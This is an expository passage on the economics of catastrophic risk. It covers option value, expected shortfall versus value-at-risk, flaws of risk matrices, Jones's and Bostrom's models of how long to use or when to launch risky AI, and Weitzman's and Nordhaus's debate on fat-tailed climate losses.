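Here E is the average over the possible cases. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the argument doesn't require any dislike of risk. He also shows that the argument is equivalent to the theory of when a firm should postpone an investment. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages.

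Option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn, according to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis. Without irreversibility, the example would favour immediate release. If the fault could do damage only in the second period, and the company could find it and withdraw the system before then, immediate release would be worth 60 + 59.4 = 119.4.

Even an irreversible step can be right. Let p be the chance of the fault. Releasing now is better when

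120 − 10,000p > 60(1 − p)

which is true when p is below about 0.6%. Arrow and Fisher made the same point about building on wild land: irreversibility reduces the benefits of going ahead, and the decision-maker should then weigh what remains against the costs in the usual way.

The company may also learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information comes from separate research, from dependent learning, where it comes only from taking the step itself. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. Dependent learning strengthens the case for taking part of the step, though not necessarily all of it. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more common in environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down. An AI developer can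 also do much of its research before release, but some faults may show up only in use.

If only use can reveal the fault, a pilot release to 5% of customers would earn 3 in the first period and, if the fault exists, cause 5% of the damage, or 500. The pilot is worth 3 − 5 + 59.4 = 57.4, compared with 20 for full release. But if a single user is enough to trigger the whole loss of 10,000, the pilot is worth 3 − 100 + 59.4 = −37.6, which is worse than every plan except a blind release in the second period. The case for staged release therefore depends on whether a smaller release makes the catastrophe smaller or less likely.

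Delay can also be dangerous, because the new system might replace an older one that could itself cause a loss of 10,000. Waiting was ahead by 39.4 when research could reveal the fault, but that advantage disappears if the older system has more than about a 0.4% chance of causing such a loss during the delay. The OECD chapter adds that the financial cost of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when it requires equipment with only one use. A model that includes only the permanent harms of release will overstate the case for waiting.

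### Cutting off the losses at a percentile

Many organisations summarise risk with value-at-risk, a statistic that ignores how large the rarest losses are. It is the level that losses will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If a release has a 0.5% chance of losing 10,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its 99% value-at-risk is zero, because there is no loss in 99.5% of cases, and it would still be zero if the possible loss were 10 million.

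Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 1%. The loss is 10,000 in half of those cases and zero in the other half, so the 99% expected shortfall is 5,000. It grows in proportion to the size of the catastrophe. Multiplying the shortfall by 1% gives 50, which is the catastrophe's whole contribution to the expected loss.

In the running example, suppose again that the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe is 0.5% under full release and 0.1% under staged release. Excluding ordinary incidents, both options have a 99% value-at-risk of zero, but expected shortfall at the same level is $50 billion for full release and $10 billion for staged release. Multiplying the $40 billion gap by the 1% tail probability gives $400 million, the same difference in expected losses that reversed the recommendation earlier.

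Value-at-risk can also mislead when a team assesses dangers one at a time. If three independent dangers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the 99% value-at-risk for each is zero. But the chance that at least one of them strikes is about 1.5%, so their combined 99% value-at-risk is at least 10,000. A team that added up the separate figures would get zero and overlook the risk.

Bank regulators replaced value-at-risk after it had failed to capture such losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, had relied mainly on value-at-risk to determine how much capital banks must hold against trading losses. The committee later acknowledged in a consultation paper that this capital was too small to absorb the losses of the 2008 financial crisis. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed a change to expected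 shortfall, which the Basel Committee (2016) adopted so that banks would measure tail risk prudently. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, use the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases. On that basis, the loss of 10,000 with a 0.5% chance has an expected shortfall of 2,000.

Expected shortfall averages the worst of the listed cases, so it cannot make up for a catastrophe that is missing from the data or the model. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) explains that the Basel rules address part of this problem by setting a separate, stricter capital requirement for banks' risks that are unsuitable for modelling.

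### Broad categories in risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or rating, usually from green for low risk to red for high risk. Organisations use them for subjects as different as road building and terrorism. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined their mathematical properties and found that, when someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix seldom shows clearly and accurately which is the greater risk. The share of pairs it gets right can be below 10%.

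One reason is what Cox calls range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. A matrix might have "below 1%" as its lowest probability band and "above $100 million" as its highest severity band. A 0.5% chance of losing $200 million, with an expected cost of $1 million, would then share a cell with a 0.5% chance of the $100 billion catastrophe, with an expected cost of $500 million. The 0.1% chance that remains under staged release would fall in that cell too, so a committee using this matrix would give the catastrophe the same rating under both plans. The publisher Wolters Kluwer gives an example from aviation, where the severity table in an international air safety manual has no suitable place for an accident with one or two deaths, so an analyst would have to put it in the same category as the loss of a full aircraft.

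Risk matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example that Cox and colleagues drew from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating, even though the one-ounce leak releases 52.5 pounds a week.

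The errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe hazards tend to be rare. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in some cases of this kind. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a two-by-two matrix and hazards whose frequency equals a constant minus their severity. If the constant is 0.75 and both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, a hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065, and it counts as medium because its frequency is high. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales has more than twice the risk, about 0.14, but counts as low. On these numbers, every hazard rated medium is less risky than every hazard rated low, so the matrix ranks such pairs less accurately than random guessing would.

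Better colouring removes only some of the errors, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Risks with the same product of probability and severity lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so some equal risks will fall in cells of different colours. Cox therefore asked only for a few minimal properties, such as that every red risk should exceed every green one. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix satisfies them all. The cell with the highest probability and severity is red, and every cell in the lowest probability band or the lowest severity band is green. A rare catastrophe would then be green however severe it was, which is reasonable only if the severity scale has a firm upper limit.

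Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's criticism on data about twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, as his argument requires, and the green category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix put the real infections in an acceptable order, since no infection rated yellow had a lower risk than one rated green. To produce a reversal, they had to add hypothetical infections from a curve they fitted to the data.

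They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* defends matrices on practical grounds, because they quickly direct attention to the most significant issues without swamping senior managers in minor ones. Cox himself recommended using them cautiously and clearly explaining the judgments involved. Krisper would rather replace matrices with numerical methods, but concedes that forgotten risks are a serious problem for those methods too.

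There is little evidence that matrices improve decisions. A review of petroleum-industry papers in the magazine JPT found no published study showing that they do, and most of the matrices it examined had inconsistent colours. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which matrices did not always communicate risk better than text. Labels showing how steeply the scales rose helped people understand them. Another proposal, which Vatanpour and colleagues attribute to the risk researcher E. S. Levine, is to make each band a fixed multiple of the one before. With tenfold bands, the $200 million loss and the $100 billion loss would be in different cells if the top band started high enough. Such a matrix is useful in a release decision for finding the dangers that need a calculation, but the calculation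 is still needed to compare the options.

### When the omission counts against release

A coarse model can also leave out very large benefits. Suppose a medical research system has a 0.1% chance of leading to an advance worth $100 billion. That chance is worth $100 million, and a company that ignored it might abandon the project because its other outcomes add up to an expected loss of $50 million. This omission matters much less in a choice between full and staged release if staging only delays the advance. If a year's delay would cost $5 billion in benefits, the expected loss at a 0.1% chance is only $5 million.

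A catastrophe that release would prevent can matter more, because it may happen during the delay and nobody can reverse it afterwards. Imagine a system that finds security flaws in software. Ordinary incidents from full release would cost $20 million more than the release earns, so the coarse model favours staged release by $20 million. But if full release would also cut the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack from 0.5% to 0.4%, by letting more organisations repair their software in time, it would avoid $100 million in expected losses and be better by $80 million. A risk matrix that lists only what could go wrong with the release omits that benefit.

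## What do economic models of AI recommend once catastrophe is included?

The running example counts everything in dollars, which works only while the worst loss is small compared with the world economy. Economists who model an AI that could kill everyone have to put a value on life and decide how much people gain from getting richer. Their recommendations range from stopping immediately to accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Much of this variation comes from how they value wealth and long life, rather than from how dangerous they think AI is.

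### How long to use a dangerous AI

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but might end humanity. Society chooses the number of years, t, for which to use it. Growth at a rate g multiplies each person's consumption by exp(gt), and a yearly extinction risk d leaves a chance of exp(−dt) that humanity survives. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately, and survivors then consume the same amount every year. If a year at consumption c has utility u(c) and being dead has utility zero, society should choose t to maximise

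exp(−dt) × u(c₀ exp(gt))

where c₀ is consumption today. The size of the population and the discount rate only multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

Using the AI slightly longer has an expected cost of d × u(c), because everyone might die. It also has a benefit of g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

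v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. The remaining life of a 40-year-old there with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or about $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. An analyst who left out extinction would set d to zero, which would make the ratio g/d infinite, so society would never stop.

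The table shows Jones's results for growth of 10% a year. The parameter γ measures risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use if d = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction | Years of use if d = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

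Doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the recommendation from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it, because g/d falls from 10 to 5 and a year of life is already worth 6 years' consumption. In all three rows, the AI is worth starting only if d is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Risk aversion then determines how long to continue. Jones calls his two values for d "completely made up", and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

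### Why the shape of utility matters

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. If today's consumption is set to 1, Jones's figures give u(c) = 6 + log c. The value of a year of life, v(c), rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before it reaches 10.

With γ = 2, the formula is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life today gives a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7. The value v(c) = 7c − 1 reaches 10 after consumption has grown by only 57%. Further growth can then add little utility compared with what people would lose if they died.

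Underestimating γ does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose d is 1% and γ is 2, but a planner assumes log utility (γ = 1) and uses the AI for 40 years. Expected utility is then 23% lower than under the best plan, which is as bad as adding a 23% chance of extinction. A planner who makes the opposite mistake, stopping after 4.5 years when utility is logarithmic, loses only 8%. Someone unsure of γ therefore has a reason to stop early.

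Estimates of γ differ too much to settle the matter. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* draws on studies that find the value people put on their lives rises by about 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%. In Jones's framework this percentage equals γ + 1/v, so with v at 6, γ is only about 0.3 to 0.8. By contrast, harsimony's 2024 blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts measured risk aversion at around 1.5.

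If γ is 0.5, a value in Lashkari's range, and d is 1%, then u(c) in Jones's model is 4 + 2√c, and expected utility keeps rising the longer society uses the AI. The best plan in the model is never to stop, although extinction then becomes practically certain. This result is a reason to distrust the extrapolation. The studies compare people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, so they provide little evidence about how anyone would value consumption a thousand times higher than today's.

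Jones faces the same difficulty when he considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite. If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. He finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. His argument is reasonable, but it means the model's cautious result depends partly on a judgment about which recommendations are acceptable.

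### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

In Jones's second model, AI is a single gamble. With some probability everyone dies at once, and otherwise growth is permanently faster. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting, first if AI does not change the death rate and then if it halves the rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

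| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because it raises the utility of a year from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually have supplied much of that gain anyway. The gains from longer life are not limited in this way, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Jones writes that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units".

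This result depends on how the model counts people. Jones adds up everyone's utility and holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster. Giving the future more weight can therefore lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%.

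In harsimony's version, AI can also change the birth rate. If it raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% when utility is proportional to population and 8% when each additional person adds less utility than the one before. harsimony warns that a society that repeatedly took risks based on proportional utility would eventually ruin itself.

### Catastrophes that people survive

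Both of Jones's models have only two outcomes, extinction and success. Lashkari lists catastrophes that need not kill anyone, such as mass unemployment, concentrated economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people get from work.

A rough calculation shows how such an outcome would change the decision. Suppose that γ = 2 and a catastrophe permanently halves everyone's consumption. The utility of a year falls from 6 to 5, which is one-sixth as bad as extinction, so a 4% yearly chance of this catastrophe counts as much as a 0.67% yearly chance of extinction. Adding that to a 1% extinction risk gives 1.67%, the level at which the AI stops being worth starting. Under the original model, which counts only the 1% extinction risk, it would be best to use the AI for 4.5 years.

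Recovery matters just as much. If consumption returned to normal after ten years, and society discounted the future at 2% a year, the same catastrophe would be only about one thirty-third as bad as extinction. The 4% yearly chance would then add 0.12 percentage points. An analyst who includes survivable catastrophes without accounting for how long they last could overstate them more than fivefold.

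Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is worse, since the survivors of a partial disaster could rebuild. Jones acknowledges this weakness and accepts that treating extinction as worse could lead to lower limits on risk.

### How much to spend on safety

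A society that is going to develop AI anyway can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with a simple estimate that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although Jones does not suggest this was the right amount.

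How much to spend depends on whether the money works. In Jones's model, the best plan satisfies

share spent on safety / share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. If we cautiously set effectiveness at 0.01, with a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8%.

The full calculation gives a much larger figure, 15.8% of output spent on safety every year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones assumes that this risk occurs once, at the end of ten years, and that safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The calculation counts only the interests of people now alive. If they also cared about one future generation as large as their own, the figure would be 29.5%.

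Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other uncertain quantities. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averages 8.1% of output, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. The average would be lower if the simulations gave more weight to small risks.

Lashkari questions whether society can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. For comparison, he notes that the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of its output on preventing and limiting climate change, and about 1% on AI investment. At Jones's baseline, safety spending would be roughly sixteen times the investment in AI. At that scale, the assumption that the money could be spent usefully is hard to check.

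Jones's model also has a single decision-maker, whereas competing companies impose risks on everyone else. In the running example, staged release also trades money for safety, since the company gives up $180 million to cut the chance of catastrophe by, say, 0.4 percentage points. If the company is worth $10 billion and cannot lose more than that, staging saves its owners only $40 million in expected catastrophe losses. They would therefore prefer full release by $140 million, even though full release leaves the world $220 million worse off. Jones says that the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly" inefficient for this reason. He leaves the remedy open but raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

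### Waiting for the risk to fall

A limit on acceptable risk only compares using AI now with never using it, so it can mislead a society that could also use AI later. Jones concedes that delay may be best while safety work is still lowering the risk. With γ = 2, growth of 10% with AI and no change in death rates, the limit in his second model is 4.9%, so using AI now at an extinction risk of 4% is better than never using it. But waiting is better still if the risk would fall by more than about 3% of its value each year. If it would fall by 10% a year, the best wait is about 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 1.2%.

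Society may also learn how dangerous AI is while it waits. Jones cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when some of its harms are irreversible. Lashkari uses their approach to criticise Jones for modelling society's decisions as one-time choices. He argues that in a more realistic model, society would decide each year how far to develop AI and how much to spend on safety, and both decisions would affect what it knew the next year. The calculation would then include the option value described earlier. It would also need an estimate of how much a year of limited use would reveal, which is uncertain.

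Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level abilities, against other disasters that could strike during a delay. Waiting is worthwhile until the yearly proportional improvement in safety falls to the yearly risk from those other disasters. On this basis, humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent from launching AGI. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, because they may die of something else before a safer system is ready.

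### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the interests of people already alive. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeded, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

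(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Let p be the chance of catastrophe at launch, and suppose safety work reduces it at a proportional rate r. Let m₀ be the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ the later rate of 1/1,400. Setting the derivative of Bostrom's formula for life expectancy to zero gives the best moment to launch:

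r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how much another year of safety work adds to the chance of success. The right side is the loss from waiting that year, because some people will die before they can benefit, minus a small correction for the year of life people enjoy while waiting. If p starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting initially gains about 2.1 percentage points a year and loses about 1.9. The gain and loss become equal after eight months.

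Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The table gives the best delay in three of his cases.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
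| Also, extra years are worth progressively less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours delay because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. A better quality of life favours haste because people would enjoy it sooner. In the right-hand column, these assumptions change the recommendation from launching immediately to waiting 29 years and back again, although the danger is the same in every row. The risk can still be very large even after a recommended wait. Under the assumptions in the last row, the chance of extinction at launch is 18%, 21% and 48% in the three cases.

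Bostrom doubts that safety work will progress at a constant rate. Researchers could learn much more once they had the finished system to study, but the easy improvements would soon run out. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk of catastrophe falls by 5% a year until then. After that it falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for another year, and then more slowly. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

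Bostrom also considers safety tests. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe would fail a given test 30% of the time, so repeated tests reveal a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed date. He adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

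### Replies to Bostrom

Much of the criticism concerned whose interests the model counts. In the replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours haste. He said he would not endorse the model's standpoint as correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

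Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay before launch much longer in Bostrom's model. In results posted below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make extinction less likely. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay would cut the chance of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people alive today could still expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120.

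Another reader pointed out that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as a powerful few using AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. If half of all failed launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk of failure in Bostrom's simplest model would fall from 97% to about 65%. A different reader thought Bostrom had deliberately excluded such outcomes along with other unusual considerations, but others replied that terrible fates are common enough in ordinary life.

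The model also mostly assumes that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. Bostrom examines what would happen if death rates fell for other reasons, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He accepts that a medical breakthrough could justify much longer delays. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer system.

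A best launch date is of little use if competition makes it impossible to enforce. Bostrom acknowledges that no single actor controls the timing, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A pause could drive development underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He regards a pause by a leading developer as relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A developer with such a lead could manage the 8-month delay in the first row of the table at best, and the 11-year delay would require its rivals to wait too.

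## How far into the tail does a model have to go?

Jones and Bostrom could include extinction in their models because they gave it a fixed utility, which limited the largest possible loss. Often nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. Climate economists have disagreed since 2009 about whether an analyst who then starts with the most likely outcomes and adds rarer ones can always safely ignore the rest at some point.

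### How limited data fatten the tail

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) asked how much people today would pay for one guaranteed unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Let c be future consumption after climate damage, divided by consumption today, and let a be risk aversion, which Jones calls γ. Ignoring impatience, a small extra amount of consumption in the future is worth c^(−a) times as much as the same amount today. If a is 2 and consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, the extra amount is worth 100 times as much. The price of the guaranteed unit is the average of c^(−a) over every possible future.

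If the logarithm of c is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average of c^(−a) is exp(a²s²/2), which is about 7.4 when a is 2 and s is 1. A normal distribution has thin tails, so this average is finite for any a and s.

But nobody knows s. In the climate case it depends on how strongly the planet reacts to greenhouse gases, which people have to estimate from limited evidence. To account for this uncertainty, a forecaster has to average many bell curves of different widths, weighting each by its plausibility given the data. The wide curves hardly affect the middle of the forecast but contribute almost all the probability of extreme outcomes. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve but has a fat tail. If ten observations suggest a standard deviation of 1, an outcome five standard deviations below the average is about 900 times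 as likely as it would be if s were known to be 1.

The table shows the effect on the average when a is 2. The last two columns give the value of an extra unit multiplied by the probability density of the logarithm of c.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Contribution if s is known | Contribution if s is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 55 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.67% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 8.7 |
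| 0.0045% | 485 million | Less than a trillionth | 353 |
| 0.0000002% | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | Practically zero | 123 million |

If the forecaster knows s, the contributions soon shrink to almost nothing. If she has to estimate s, they keep growing and their total is infinite, because the value of an extra unit rises exponentially as the logarithm of c falls, while the probabilities shrink only as a power of that fall. More data would make the probabilities shrink faster, but still only as a power, so no finite number of observations makes the total finite. If a is above 1, expected utility also has no lower limit.

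Weitzman's result holds for many starting distributions besides the bell curve. It does require that, before seeing the data, the forecaster gives very large values of s a probability that falls no faster than a power of s. Stronger prior beliefs could make the answer finite, but its size would then depend on exactly how strong they were.

### Where to cut

Weitzman avoided the conclusion that people should pay an infinite price by setting a minimum level of consumption, one as bad as death. He derived this minimum from λ, the value of avoiding death measured in years of consumption. If a is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Weitzman put λ at roughly 100 for a single human life but thought it could be much higher for civilisation.

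With a at 2, his assumptions imply that a society would give up this share of its consumption to remove a probability q of a fatal catastrophe:

share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

If q is 0.5%, the share is 33% when λ is 100 and 83% when λ is 1,000. Weitzman showed, in what he called the dismal theorem, that for any finite amount of data, the price of a guaranteed future unit grows without limit as λ does. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mainly on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, the philosopher David Frank (2017) asks whether the value of a civilisation is the sum of the values of the lives in it.

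The theorem also explains why no general rule exists for cutting off a fat tail. If a tail is thin and its shape is known, an analyst can show that outcomes beyond a chosen point add little. In the table's known-spread case, removing every outcome below 0.67% of today's consumption changes the average by about 0.1%. A particular cut to a fat tail might still be harmless, but the analyst cannot assume so without examining what lies beyond it.

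Evidence about ordinary outcomes may not be enough to tell whether a problem has a fat or a thin tail. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compared two distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both had a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 6°C was 6% with the fat tail and 2% with the thin one. The chance of exceeding 10°C was 1.4% with the fat tail and 0.00007% with the thin one, a 20,000-fold difference.

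### Moving the cut-off

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) divides decision problems into three classes. Under tail irrelevance, rare events make little or no difference to the policy or its outcome. Under weak tail dominance, they have a large effect, but the answer converges as the analyst includes ever rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, the answer never converges, so there may be no best policy.

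Nordhaus used building rules near an earthquake fault to show how an analyst could tell which class a problem belongs to. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and so on. They can stop if the recommended distance hardly changes, but if it keeps growing, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, the problem shows strong tail dominance.

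How far into the tail a model has to go depends on how fast damage grows as probability falls. In a simplified example, an earthquake with a 1% yearly chance would do $100 million of damage, an expected loss of $1 million a year, and the other possible earthquakes are ten times rarer, a hundred times rarer, and so on. If damage triples with each tenfold drop in probability, the total expected loss approaches $1.43 million a year, and a model that stops at 1% captures 70% of it. If damage grows eightfold, the total approaches $5 million, and even a cut-off of 0.001% misses about 41%. If damage grows twentyfold, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The total is finite only if damage grows less than tenfold per step, since at tenfold every step adds the same amount.

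Climate change may be a case of weak tail dominance. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5% or less. Such outcomes account for around half of the expected loss from climate change, or more, according to Quiggin's *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018). He points out that most dangers people insure against, such as a car crash in any given year, are extremely unlikely by the same definition.

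### When expected utility is finite

Nordhaus also simplified the dismal theorem, so that a reader can check with school calculus when the expected loss is infinite. Suppose that near zero the probability density of consumption is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Let utility be −c^(1−a), with a above 1. Multiplying the two gives −c^(k+1−a). The expected loss from all outcomes between a cut-off ε and today's level of 1 is then proportional to

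[1 − ε^(k+2−a)] / (k + 2 − a)

As ε approaches zero, this stays finite only if k + 2 − a is positive. If k + 2 − a is negative, the term with ε grows without limit. If it is zero, the formula becomes log(1/ε), which also grows without limit, but slowly.

| Lowest consumption included | a = 2, k = 1.5 | a = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.646 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 0.666 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 0.667 | 61 |
| 0.01% | 0.667 | 198 |

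In the middle column, k + 2 − a is 1.5, and an analyst could safely stop at 1% of today's consumption. In the right-hand column, k + 2 − a is −0.5, and no stopping point is safe, even though consumption has only about a one-in-a-million chance of falling below 0.1% of today's level.

Weitzman's argument concerns the average value of an extra unit of consumption, c^(−a), which is finite only if k + 1 − a is above zero. This is stricter than the condition for finite expected utility. When a = 2.5 and k = 1.5, expected utility is finite, but k + 1 − a is exactly zero, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. Nordhaus's draft mistakenly gives these values as a case where both averages are finite.

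Weitzman's fat tail is also much fatter than most of those Nordhaus considered, because it applies to the logarithm of consumption. A Student-t distribution for log consumption, when converted to consumption, behaves near zero roughly like k = −1. Expected utility is then negative infinity for any a above 1, and the average value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite for any positive a.

Nordhaus examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to find out whether real economic disasters have such a tail. Falls of more than 50% occurred in 1.1% of country-years. He estimated that the chance of output falling below a fraction c of its earlier level shrinks roughly as c³, and concluded that risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the dismal theorem to apply. In the notation above, k is 2, so his figure of 4 is the threshold for expected utility,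 and the threshold for the value of an extra unit is 3. Both are above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman used.

The margin is narrower for the worst disasters. For falls of more than 70%, the power was only about 2.4 and very imprecisely estimated, and the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Past collapses are also imperfect evidence about a global one, since a ruined country could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

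### Does an infinite loss change the choice?

Nordhaus thought it unrealistic to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. With relative risk aversion above 1, Weitzman's original utility function implies that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which leaves open whether people may disregard a tiny probability of a finite loss.

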